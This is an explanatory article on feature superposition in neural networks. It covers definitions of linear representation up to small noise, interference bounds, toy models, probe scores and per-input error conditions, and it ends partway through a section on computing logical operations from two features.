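# Feature superposition: definitions of linear representation up to small noise

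## Features, directions and interference

In feature superposition, one layer of a neural network stores many properties of an input along overlapping directions, usually more properties than the layer has dimensions. This would explain how a layer that outputs a few thousand numbers can represent far more than a few thousand properties. Because the directions overlap, reading one property back also picks up traces of the others. Researchers therefore say that a network represents features linearly up to small noise, and their definitions differ over what the noise is and how small it has to be.

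The idea began in work on word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked how a single vector can represent a word with several senses, such as "tie" (a garment, a drawn match, a physical act). They found that the vector lies close to a weighted sum of the vectors that the senses would have had as separate words. For 300-dimensional embeddings, they used about 2,000 shared directions, with at most five for any one word. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found something similar in InceptionV1, an image classifier. One layer had a neuron that detected cars, and the next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They called this superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, then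 deliberately produced superposition in small networks trained on artificial data whose true features they knew.

### The additive model

A layer turns each input x into a list of d numbers, the activation vector a(x). A feature f_i(x) is a property of the input with a numerical value, often 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its active features include tennis, the two players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory, while nearly all other features are inactive. If at most k of the m features are active on any one input, the features are sparse when k is much smaller than m.

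The additive model connects features to activations. Each feature has a feature vector φ_i, a fixed list of d numbers that the feature adds to the activation vector when it is active, in proportion to its value:

a(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) φ_i + e(x)

The sum runs over all m features, and the residual e(x) is the part of the activation vector that they do not account for. The features can be complicated functions of the input. Elhage and colleagues stress that only the step from feature values to activations is linear.

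If the residual e(x) can be arbitrarily large, the equation holds for every network and every list of features, because e(x) absorbs whatever is left over. The equation becomes a claim about a network only when we limit the residual or the errors it causes. Peng and colleagues set the strictest limit by assuming there is no residual. Arora and colleagues gave each word an error vector and looked for directions that kept those vectors short.

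### Reading a feature back

To read a feature from an activation vector, one takes a dot product: multiply two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, call the vector that does this job for feature i its read-off vector, r_i. Putting the additive model into the dot product splits the reading into three parts, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, set out:

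r_i · a(x) = (r_i · φ_i) f_i(x) + Σ_{j≠i} (r_i · φ_j) f_j(x) + r_i · e(x)

The first term is the signal, which equals the feature's true value when r_i · φ_i is 1. The middle sum is interference, the noise from other active features, and the last term is noise from the residual. Interference disappears when feature i is the only active feature on the list, but the residual can still distort the reading because it comes from whatever the list leaves out.

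Interference can raise or lower a reading, and it is not always harmful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that networks can arrange features that tend to occur together so that each raises the other's reading when both are present.

Researchers seldom know r_i in advance, so they usually fit it on labelled examples. The fitted function is called a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), cited in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), showed that linear classifiers could pick out features such as cats and dogs more easily in deeper layers of vision networks.

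### Two features in a plane, then three

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores two features, with φ_1 = (1, 0) and φ_2 = (0.6, 0.8), and no residual. The feature vectors overlap, since their dot product is 0.6 and perpendicular (orthogonal) vectors would give 0. If only feature 2 is active and one reads feature 1 with its own feature vector, the reading is 0.6 instead of the correct value, 0.

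Better read-off vectors remove the problem. Take r_1 = (1, −0.75) and r_2 = (0, 1.25). When both features are active, the activation vector is (1.6, 0.8), and the readings are 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 and 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. When only feature 2 is active, the activation vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the readings are 0 and 1. These readings recover both features exactly on every input, even though φ_1 and φ_2 overlap, because r_1 is orthogonal to φ_2 and r_2 is orthogonal to φ_1.

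We now add a third feature with φ_3 = (0, 1) and try r_3 = (0, 1) as its read-off vector. The products r_i · φ_j are as follows.

| | φ_1 | φ_2 | φ_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_1 | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| r_2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| r_3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

With only feature 3 active, the reading for feature 2 is 1.25, higher than when feature 2 itself is active. No choice of read-off vectors removes all of the errors. For features 2 and 3 to have no effect on the reading for feature 1, r_1 would have to be orthogonal to both φ_2 and φ_3. These point in two different directions in a plane, so the only vector in the plane orthogonal to both is (0, 0), which gives a reading of 0 for every input.

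Interference is spread evenly if the three feature vectors have length 1, sit at 120 degrees to one another, and each serve as their own read-off vector. Each feature then reads as 1 when it alone is active and as −0.5 when one of the others is active instead. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves a general bound which implies that, for three features in a plane, the largest interference is at least half the signal. The paper states the bound as a ratio because shrinking the read-off vectors reduces the interference and the signal by the same factor.

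Moderate shrinking does help, though. Suppose the features are binary, and we multiply each read-off vector in the 120-degree arrangement by two thirds and add one sixth to each reading. With at most one feature active, every reading is now within 1/6 of the truth. The error grows to 1/2 with two active and 5/6 with all three active. When all three are active, their feature vectors cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0), the same as when nothing is active. As Shi and colleagues point out for the same arrangement, no decoder, linear or otherwise, can tell those two inputs apart. Whether this layer represents its three features thus depends on how much error one tolerates and which inputs one considers.

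### Why some error is unavoidable

The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. The products r_i · φ_j form a table with m rows and m columns, as above. Recovering every feature exactly, whatever combination is active, requires this table to be the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. But each row comes from a vector r_i with only d coordinates, so at most d rows can be linearly independent, which means the table has rank at most d. (In the table above, the bottom row is 0.8 times the middle one.) The identity matrix has rank m, so the two cannot be equal when m is greater than d.

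A definition of linear representation that allows more features than dimensions must state a tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, no layer would satisfy it if the features varied freely.

Borobia and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the tolerance. At least one ratio of interference to signal must be √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))) or larger. When m is many times larger than d, this is close to 1/√d, or about 0.016 for a layer with 4,096 dimensions. This minimum is small, but the bound does not guarantee that it can be achieved. Olah and colleagues note that only d directions can be exactly orthogonal in a d-dimensional space, while the number that can be almost orthogonal grows exponentially with d.

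Sparsity matters because interference adds up. If each active feature disturbs a reading by 0.016, five disturb it by at most 0.08. A hundred whose effects all had the same sign would disturb it by 1.6, enough to obscure a feature whose value is 1.

Whether the noise counts as small also depends on how one measures the error. Shi and colleagues show that when m features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, any linear readout of all of them from d dimensions loses, on average, at least a fraction 1 − d/m of their variance. With ten features per dimension, that is at least nine tenths. But a rare feature has very little variance, so the error can still be small on every input.

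### Feature vectors are not read-off vectors

In the additive model, each feature has two directions, one for writing it into the activation vector and one for reading it out. The two can differ, as they do in the two-feature example. Adding φ_1 to an activation vector there raises the reading for feature 1 by exactly 1 and leaves the reading for feature 2 unchanged. Adding r_1, the direction found by fitting a probe, raises the reading for feature 1 by about 1.56 and lowers the reading for feature 2 by about 0.94, which is nearly enough to switch feature 2 off.

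The gap can be much wider than this. Garg and colleagues start from a large set of almost orthogonal vectors c_i of length 1, together with two more such vectors, u and v. The feature vectors are φ_i = c_i + 3u, and the read-off vectors are r_i = c_i + 3v. The feature vectors point in nearly the same direction because they share the large component 3u, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them is about 0.9. Each feature vector is also nearly orthogonal to its own read-off vector, with a cosine of about 0.1. The readings still work, because r_i · φ_i is close to 1 and r_i · φ_j is close to 0 for any other feature j, provided that the starting vectors are close enough to orthogonal. Recovery requires each read-off vector to be nearly orthogonal to the feature vectors of the *other* features, but it doesn't require the feature vectors to be nearly orthogonal to one another.

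Garg and colleagues also prove that if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the permitted error is small, then φ_i and r_i must point in nearly the same direction and different features must have nearly orthogonal vectors. Arrangements without these properties need longer vectors to keep interference small, and a longer read-off vector r_i magnifies the noise from the residual. In the construction above, r_i has a length of about 3.2, so a residual of length 0.1 can shift a reading by as much as 0.32.

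Sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers train to find feature directions, have separate weights for reading and writing features. Garg and colleagues observe that people have disagreed over which set of weights holds the "true" feature vectors. On their account, a feature has one vector for reading and one for writing.

### Superposition is not polysemanticity

Much of the interest in superposition comes from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property shared by the three. Superposition would explain such neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature. But a layer can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition.

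Rotation is the simplest way to make neurons polysemantic without making features interfere. If two features lie along the axes of a plane, with φ_1 = (1, 0) and φ_2 = (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. The feature vectors are still orthogonal, however, and the dot product of the activation vector with each one still recovers its feature exactly. Rotation preserves the dot products between feature vectors, so it cannot create or remove overlap.

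For this reason Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of feature vectors rather than neurons. The vectors must overlap, and some decoder must recover the features to within a stated tolerance. Elhage and colleagues define it more simply as having more features than dimensions. Only the first definition covers the example with φ_1 = (1, 0) and φ_2 = (0.6, 0.8), where the vectors overlap but do not outnumber the dimensions. This difference matters little, because a change of coordinates that stretches as well as rotates would make the two vectors orthogonal. The hard questions arise when there are more features than dimensions, since no change of coordinates can then make all the vectors orthogonal.

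Computation can mix features in a neuron too. The 2024 forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small network that learns to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural method uses the squares of x + y and x − y, so its neurons respond to both inputs even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network has room for both. Chance can have the same effect. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Random starting weights still assigned several features to one neuron, and training preserved the arrangement. Establishing that a layer holds more features than dimensions therefore requires identifying the features and showing that more than d of them can be read back within the tolerance, not just finding neurons that respond to several features.

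## Toy models and definitions by average error

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model, so nobody can check directly whether a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues could check this in their toy networks because the features were artificial. They trained each network to pass the features through a narrow layer and reconstruct them, then inspected the weights to see which features it had kept. Later researchers drew more general definitions from the experiment. The definitions in this section all measure average error over a collection of inputs, so a layer can satisfy them and still have large errors on some inputs.

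### The model

An input to the toy network is a list of m feature values. Elhage and colleagues set each value to 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise drew it at random between 0 and 1. A feature is therefore active with probability p = 1 − S. They also gave each feature an importance I_i. They chose this setup because they believed that most real features are absent from most inputs (few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King), that features far outnumber neurons, and that some features are more useful than others.

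A matrix W with d rows and m columns, the encoder, turns the feature values into an activation vector, a = Wf. Column i of W is the feature vector φ_i, so this is the additive model with no residual. To read the features back, the network multiplies by the transpose Wᵀ, adds a constant b_i (the bias) to each reading and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero:

f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

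The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is φ_i · φ_j, so the output for a single feature is

f̂_i = ReLU(‖φ_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (φ_i · φ_j) f_j + b_i)

where ‖φ_i‖ is the length, or norm, of the feature vector. Each feature vector doubles as its own read-off vector. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, weighted by importance:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (f_i − f̂_i)²

If the layer doesn't store a feature, a positive bias makes the network output that feature's average value, which is the best constant output. If the layer stores a feature along with others, a negative bias can push small amounts of interference below zero, where the ReLU removes them.

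Without the ReLU, the network never gains by storing more than d features. Elhage and colleagues show that its loss then behaves roughly like

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖φ_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (φ_j · φ_i)²

The sum over single features falls as the network represents more of them, while the sum over pairs rises as their vectors overlap. In the linear network, the error added by overlap always cancels the error removed by representing an extra feature, so the network keeps the d most important features and drops the rest, much as principal component analysis would.

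The ReLU removes the error from some overlaps when only one feature is active. If that is feature i, with value 1, the loss on feature j becomes I_j ReLU(φ_j · φ_i + b_j)². This is zero if the overlap is negative, or small enough for a negative bias to cancel. Such overlaps cause error only when several features are active together, which seldom happens with rare features. For example, two independent features that each appear on one input in a hundred appear together on one in ten thousand.

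### Which features the layer represents

Elhage and colleagues use the norm of a feature's column to decide whether the layer represents that feature. In the output formula, ‖φ_i‖² multiplies the feature's own value, so a norm near 1 roughly preserves that value and a norm near 0 removes it.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes an experiment on networks with 20 features and five dimensions, in which each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network represented only the five most important, at right angles to each other. Networks trained on sparser features stored extra ones in opposite pairs, with φ_j = −φ_i. As sparsity increased, the less important features paired up before the most important ones, and at high sparsity every feature shared its direction with others.

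To measure this sharing, they rescale a feature's vector φ_i to length 1, giving φ̂_i, and sum the squares of its dot products with all the other feature vectors: Σ_{j≠i} (φ̂_i · φ_j)². The sum is 0 if the feature is at right angles to all the others. A value of 1 or more means some group of other features can move the reading as much as the feature itself can.

They also calculate what fraction of a dimension each feature gets, which they call its dimensionality:

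D_i = ‖φ_i‖² / Σ_j (φ̂_i · φ_j)²

The sum here includes feature i itself. A feature with a direction to itself has D_i = 1, and each feature in an opposite pair has D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Shi and colleagues point out that D_i equals the "capacity" that Scherlis and colleagues studied, and that the D_i values add up to at most d.

### Five features in a plane

In one small example, a network had two dimensions in which to store five features of varying importance. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five, with their vectors pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

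In the pentagon, neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees apart, so if all have length 1, their dot products are 0.31 and −0.81. When one feature has value 1 and the rest 0, the active feature's reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the remaining two are −0.81. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros. Removing the 0.31s as well requires a negative bias, and longer vectors to make up for what the bias subtracts from the active feature's reading. Vectors of length 1.20 with a bias of −0.45 give 1 for the active feature and 0 for the other four. Weak signals shrink, however, so a feature with value 0.5 gives a reading of 0.28.

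Two active features can cause a worse error. If they are not neighbours, both read 0, and the inactive feature between them reads 0.45. Training doesn't remove this error because it is uncommon. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are active on only about 8% of inputs.

In the pentagon with vectors of length 1, the sharing measure is 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81², or about 1.5. Most of this comes from negative overlaps, which the ReLU removes, so less interference remains in the output. Each feature has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5.

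Larger networks produced other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and found that the dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions, which they matched to particular shapes:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
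| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A 30-dimensional layer can hold many of these shapes in orthogonal subspaces, so features in different subspaces do not interfere. Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions were especially common over a wide range of sparsities.

The shapes depend on how often features are active and which ones occur together. Elhage and colleagues started with five identical features in a plane, each active 5% of the time, and made one rarer. The pentagon at first stretched, giving the other four more room. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched abruptly to two pairs of opposite vectors, with the rare feature's vector at zero. Features that tended to occur together ended up at right angles where there was room and side by side where there wasn't, while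 features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other. Elhage and colleagues thought the tidy geometry was probably due in part to their toy model, and warned against expecting the same shapes in real networks.

### Counting by norms

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) keeps the toy model and makes the norm test explicit by counting a feature as represented if its norm exceeds 1/2. This classification is not very sensitive to the exact cut-off, because the norms in the paper's networks clustered near 0 and 1.

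They also found that, for the same data, the count depends on weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. The layer represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions under strong decay, and nearly all the features under weak or negative decay. Their version of negative decay pulls every norm towards 1, so a norm above 1/2 partly reflects the training rule and does not necessarily mean that the network can recover the feature. When nearly every feature passed the norm test, the error from ignored features was close to zero, but the total error was not, because the features still overlapped.

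Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, replaced the cut-off with a smooth count called the participation ratio:

(Σ_i ‖φ_i‖²)² / Σ_i ‖φ_i‖⁴

This count equals n if n feature vectors have the same norm and the rest are zero. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 equally common and important features, with an average of 50 active per input. In narrow layers, the norms split into two groups, one close to zero, although nothing distinguished the features in advance. The count still exceeded d at every width they report, and it rose as they widened the layer until all 10,000 features were represented.

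They explain the change by comparing two sources of error. Ignoring a feature adds the same error at any width, whereas representing it causes interference that weakens as the layer widens. Full representation becomes worthwhile at a width that grows roughly as E log(m/E), where E is the average number of active features.

These measures all describe how the layer writes features, and none shows how accurately a decoder can read them back. Shrinking every feature vector by a factor of a thousand would change neither the participation ratio nor the dimensionalities. A definition of representation therefore needs a condition on the decoder's readings.

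### ReLU-linear representation

Hänni and colleagues extracted such a condition from the toy model and called it ReLU-linear representation. A layer represents m binary features in this sense, with error ε, if there is a matrix R whose rows are read-off vectors r_i such that

E_x ‖f(x) − ReLU(R a(x))‖₂ < ε

The expression inside the double bars is the list of errors for all m features on one input. The bars take the square root of the sum of the squared errors, and E_x averages the result over the inputs. The definition lets a ReLU remove negative interference, as the toy network does, but unlike the toy network it gives every feature the same importance and lets the read-off vectors differ from the feature vectors.

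A definition by average error can count a rare feature as represented even when the layer carries no information about it. Suppose the feature is present on a fraction p of inputs and we set its read-off vector to zero, so the reading is always 0. The error is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, so the average error is p. If p is less than ε, the feature counts as represented. With ε = 0.01, any layer would represent a feature that appears on one input in a thousand, including a layer that outputs the same activation vector for every input.

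Adding the errors of all the features together rules out some sets of features that the layer does not store, but not all of them. If many features are active on every input, reading them all as zero gives a large error. But if 99 features are each active on one input in 10,000, an average of only 0.0099 are active per input, so reading them all as zero still passes at ε = 0.01. Similarly, if a set of features passes with error to spare, one can add features that the layer does not store and the set will still pass, as long as the added features are rare enough.

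Most features may be rare. Liu and colleagues note that the frequencies of words and phrases in natural language follow a power law, with a few common items and a long tail of uncommon ones. An absolute limit on average error is weakest for rare features. The toy model's loss has the same weakness, since ignoring a rare feature barely raises it, but Elhage and colleagues could look at the columns of W to see whether the model represented the feature.

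### Measuring error against variance

Prieto and colleagues close this loophole by comparing a feature's error with how much the feature varies. For a decoder ψ that estimates feature values from the activation vector, they compute a score for each feature, the coefficient of determination:

R²_i = 1 − E[(f_i − ψ(a)_i)²] / Var[f_i]

A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always outputs the feature's average scores 0. A binary feature that is present with probability p has variance p(1 − p). A decoder that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of p, so it scores −p/(1 − p), which is just below 0 for a rare feature. Rarity alone no longer gives a decoder a good score, because it shrinks the variance along with the error.

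The resulting definition of superposition requires a set of features to satisfy two clauses. The interference clause requires each feature's vector to have a non-zero dot product with that of at least one other feature in the set. The recoverability clause requires a single decoder to give every feature in the set a score of at least 1 − ε.

For example, if ε = 0.1 and a feature is present on one input in a thousand, the permitted mean squared error is about 0.0001. A decoder that outputs only 0 or 1 can then be wrong on about one input in 10,000, counting both misses and false positives. Under an absolute limit of 0.1 on the mean squared error, it could be wrong on one input in ten.

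The interference clause is much less restrictive. It sets no minimum overlap, and the dot products in a trained network are hardly ever exactly zero, so almost any set of features satisfies it.

The definition also doesn't require a feature's reading to come from its own feature vector. Suppose two features always occur together, with φ_1 = (0.001, 0) and φ_2 = (1, 0). A decoder can detect feature 2 and output the result for both, so both score 1 even though the layer barely stores feature 1. Prieto and colleagues found a milder case in Wikipedia text, where the word "Beatles" scored above 0.5 largely because of the words around it. A high score means that a decoder can detect the feature from the activation vector, even if the feature's own vector is very short.

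They then divide superposition by the kind of decoder it needs. A feature is in *linear superposition* if some linear decoder, possibly with a constant term, reaches 1 − ε. It is in *non-linear superposition* if some decoder reaches 1 − ε but no linear one does.

Linear superposition with more features than dimensions can be possible when the features do not vary freely. The argument about rank in the previous section assumed that they do. In a collection where cats and dogs are the only pets and never appear together, the feature "mentions a pet" always equals the sum of "mentions a cat" and "mentions a dog". With φ_cat = (1, 0), φ_dog = (0, 1) and φ_pet = (1, 1), the activation vector is (2, 1) for a cat and (1, 2) for a dog. The read-off vectors (2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 1/3) recover all three features exactly from two dimensions. Prieto and colleagues show more generally that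 linear recovery can be exact for any number of features if they vary in no more than d independent ways.

### Two features in one dimension

Independent features behave quite differently, as Shi and colleagues show with an example small enough to solve completely. A one-dimensional layer stores two independent binary features, f_1 and f_2, each present with probability p. Their feature vectors are +1 and −1, so the activation is a = f_1 − f_2. The decoder estimates f_1 as ReLU(a) and f_2 as ReLU(−a).

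| Features present | Probability | Activation | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Feature 1 only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Feature 2 only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 and 1 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The decoder fails only when both features are present, since they cancel and it reads both as absent. The mean squared error for each feature is therefore p². Dividing by the variance gives

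R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This approaches 1 as the features become rare. It is about 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. For any tolerance ε, the pair satisfies the recoverability clause when p is at most ε/(1 + ε).

A linear decoder for feature 1 can only multiply the activation by a number c and add a constant. A larger c improves the reading when feature 1 is present alone and worsens it when feature 2 is present alone, and these two cases are equally common. Mean squared error is lowest when c = 1/2 and the constant is p. The reading is then p + 1/2 for feature 1 alone, p − 1/2 for feature 2 alone, and p for neither or both. The mean squared error is p(1 − p)/2, half the variance of feature 1, so R² is 1/2 for every value of p. For any ε below 1/2, the two features are in non-linear superposition once they are rare enough.

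At p = 0.01, the possible decoders for one feature compare as follows.

| Decoder | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Best linear | 0.00495 | 0.5 |
| Always the average, 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

A tolerance of 0.01 on the squared error would admit all four, including the two that ignore the activation altogether.

The example also shows why training would favor this arrangement. If the layer stored only feature 1 and always read feature 2 as 0, the total squared error would be p. Storing both gives 2p², which is lower whenever p is below 1/2. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size while varying the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. The best solution switched abruptly between ignoring the second feature, giving it the whole dimension, and storing the two features in opposite directions. Shi and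 colleagues mention an exact calculation by Tom McGrath, for a version without a bias, in which there is also another solution. When both features are common and important, their weights can both settle near 0.71, and the layer then stores something close to their sum.

The score is near 1 even though the decoder is wrong about both features whenever both are present. No other decoder could do better on those inputs without misreading inputs with neither feature, because the two kinds of input produce the same activation. This layer would fail a definition that limits the error on every input, unless the definition excluded inputs with both features. The score also depends on the data. With the same weights and decoder, R² falls from 0.99 to 0.57 if p rises from 0.01 to 0.3.

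### What a low probe score means

Shi and colleagues conclude that a linear probe's low score does not show that a feature is absent. In the one-dimensional example, the best linear probe leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a decoder with one extra step recovers almost all of it.

The cap of 1/2 is one case of the previous section's bound on linear readouts, which limits the average R² of uncorrelated features to at most d/m, however well a non-linear decoder might do. Most linear probes of this kind would therefore perform poorly on a layer that relied heavily on non-linear superposition. The bound also means that uncorrelated features can be in linear superposition only if there are at most d/(1 − ε) of them, which is about 11% more than the number of dimensions when ε = 0.1. Larger sets need correlations between features, like those between cats, dogs and pets.

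The limit applies to probes that estimate a feature's value, but many probes only classify inputs. In the one-dimensional layer, the rule "feature 1 is present if a is greater than 1/2" is wrong only when both features are present, so at p = 0.01 it is right on 99.99% of inputs. The cut-off is a non-linear step that does the same job as the ReLU. A regression probe and a classification probe can therefore give opposite impressions of the same feature, and a low score means little unless the kind of probe is reported with it.

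A low score doesn't show that the feature is present, either. Success with a more flexible decoder is harder to interpret, because a flexible enough decoder may work out the feature from other information in the activation vector. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason Hewitt and Manning used a linear probe to look for grammatical structure in activations. They did not want the probe to learn the task itself.

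### Packing degree

Any count of the features in superposition depends on the decoder, because recovery does. Shi and colleagues define the *packing degree* of a layer as the size of the largest set of features that meets both of Prieto and colleagues' clauses, divided by d. A packing degree must be stated with its tolerance, feature distribution and decoder class, meaning the kind of function allowed to recover the features. For the one-dimensional layer with rare features and a tolerance below 1/2, the packing degree is 2 if the decoder may use a ReLU and 0 if it must be linear.

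Allowing every possible decoder makes the count almost meaningless. Suppose a one-dimensional layer gives its binary features the vectors 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The activation is a number whose binary digits show which features are present. For example, 0.101 means that features 1 and 3 are present and feature 2 is absent. A decoder that reads the digits recovers every feature perfectly, and all the vectors overlap, so the packing degree can be arbitrarily large. This encoding requires unlimited numerical precision. Shi and colleagues observe that the number of dimensions limits how many messages a layer can carry only if one also assumes limited precision or some noise.

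The interference clause can also exclude recoverable features from the count. Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores one feature along its own dimension and two rare features in opposite directions along the other. A ReLU decoder can recover all three, but the first feature doesn't overlap with the others, so it cannot belong to a set that satisfies the interference clause. The largest eligible set has two members, and the packing degree is 1. A packing degree above 1 shows that the layer holds more recoverable features than dimensions, but a degree of 1 or less does not rule this out.

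### One feature, one layer, one set of inputs

The definitions so far assume a known list of features, and Prieto and colleagues' definition also assumes known feature vectors. Lee and colleagues propose a condition that needs neither, so it is easier to apply to a trained network. They wanted to make claims about linear representation falsifiable. A counterexample cannot refute the claim that some features are linear, because one can always reply that the nonlinear feature is not one of them.

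They argue that a testable claim must name the model, the layer, the feature and the distribution of inputs. The choice of feature can matter a lot. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of a network that had learned the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99% of the time. The inputs matter too. One set of word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

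The first half of Lee and colleagues' definition concerns whether a representation has formed. (The second half concerns whether the model uses it.) For a feature with a single numerical value, the layer linearly represents the feature if there are a read-off vector r and a constant c such that

E_{x∼D}[ℓ(r · a(x) + c, f(x))] ≤ ε

Here D is the stated distribution of inputs, and the loss function ℓ measures how far the reading is from the truth. The researcher chooses ℓ and ε as part of specifying the feature.

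Ordinary probe accuracy is a special case. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, the average loss is 1 minus the accuracy, so the condition requires an accuracy of at least 1 − ε. Linear recoverability, as Prieto and colleagues define it, is another special case. If ℓ is the squared error divided by the feature's variance, the average loss is 1 − R², so the condition requires an R² of at least 1 − ε.

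Because ℓ can be chosen freely, the condition can have the same problem with rare features. A classifier that always answers "absent" is 99% accurate for a feature present on 1% of inputs, so it passes at ε = 0.01 without using the activation vector. To prevent this, one can set ε well below the feature's frequency or divide the loss by the variance. The choice of ℓ can also change whether a feature counts as linearly represented. In the one-dimensional layer at p = 0.01, with a tolerance of 0.001, both features count if ℓ measures classification errors, but neither does if ℓ is the squared error divided by the variance.

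The condition applies to one feature at a time and does not require features to overlap, so meeting it is not evidence of superposition. A layer with a separate neuron for each feature would meet the condition for every feature.

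## A bound on read-off error for every input

A definition can require an accurate reading on every input instead of limiting the average error. A feature found on one input in a million then matters as much as a common one, and a decoder that always outputs zero fails. Hänni and colleagues compare two such conditions for binary features and prefer the stricter one because it guarantees that the next layer can compute with the features.

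### Linear separability

The weaker condition is linear separability. A feature is linearly separable on a set of inputs X if some vector r_i satisfies

r_i · a(x) < r_i · a(x′)

for every input x in X that lacks the feature and every input x′ in X that has it. A hyperplane at right angles to r_i then divides the two groups of activation vectors, so a linear classifier can sort them without a mistake.

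Separability does not require a large gap. The readings could run from 0 to 0.499 when the feature is absent and from 0.501 to 1 when it is present.

### ε-linear representation

The stricter condition requires the reading to be close to the feature's actual value. A layer ε-linearly represents the features f_1, …, f_m on X if there are read-off vectors r_1, …, r_m such that

|r_i · a(x) − f_i(x)| < ε for every feature i and every input x in X.

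Each r_i is chosen before the input, so the same vector must work for every input in X. All the features share one tolerance, so a single badly read feature disqualifies the whole list, even though the others would pass without it. A single bad input is also enough for failure, because X has no probabilities attached. In theoretical work X usually contains every combination of at most k active features, but for a trained network it can only be a sample of inputs.

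Hänni and colleagues also fold a constant c_i into r_i by treating one coordinate of the activation vector as fixed. Written separately, the constant makes the reading r_i · a(x) + c_i and shifts every reading for feature i by the same amount. Garg and colleagues use the same inequality without the constant, for features with values between −1 and 1.

If ε is at most 1/2, every feature that meets this condition is linearly separable, because its readings stay below ε when it is absent and above 1 − ε when it is present. The converse is guaranteed only at ε = 1/2, the loosest useful tolerance. When X is finite, shrinking and shifting the readings of any separable feature can bring them all within 1/2 of the truth. A smaller error requires the readings in each group, absent and present, to span a narrower range relative to the gap between the groups. If both groups have width w and the gap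 is g, the smallest achievable maximum error along that direction is w/(2(w + g)). This is about 0.498 for the readings above, and 1/3 for readings that run from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1.

Limiting each error can also rank decoders differently from limiting the total error. Suppose a layer has 10,000 features, one of them active. A decoder that outputs all zeros makes one error of size 1, so its error vector has length 1. A decoder that is off by 0.05 on every feature has an error vector of length 0.05 × √10,000 = 5. ReLU-linear representation uses this length, so the first decoder scores better even though it misses the only active feature. Under the new condition, which limits each error separately, the second decoder passes at any ε above 0.05, while the first needs an ε above 1.

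### Computing with two features

Suppose a layer ε-linearly represents f_1 and f_2, and let s be the sum of their readings. Without error, s would equal how many of the two features are present. A ReLU layer can compute logical operations on the features from s.

| Features present | s | AND: ReLU(s − 1) | OR: ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

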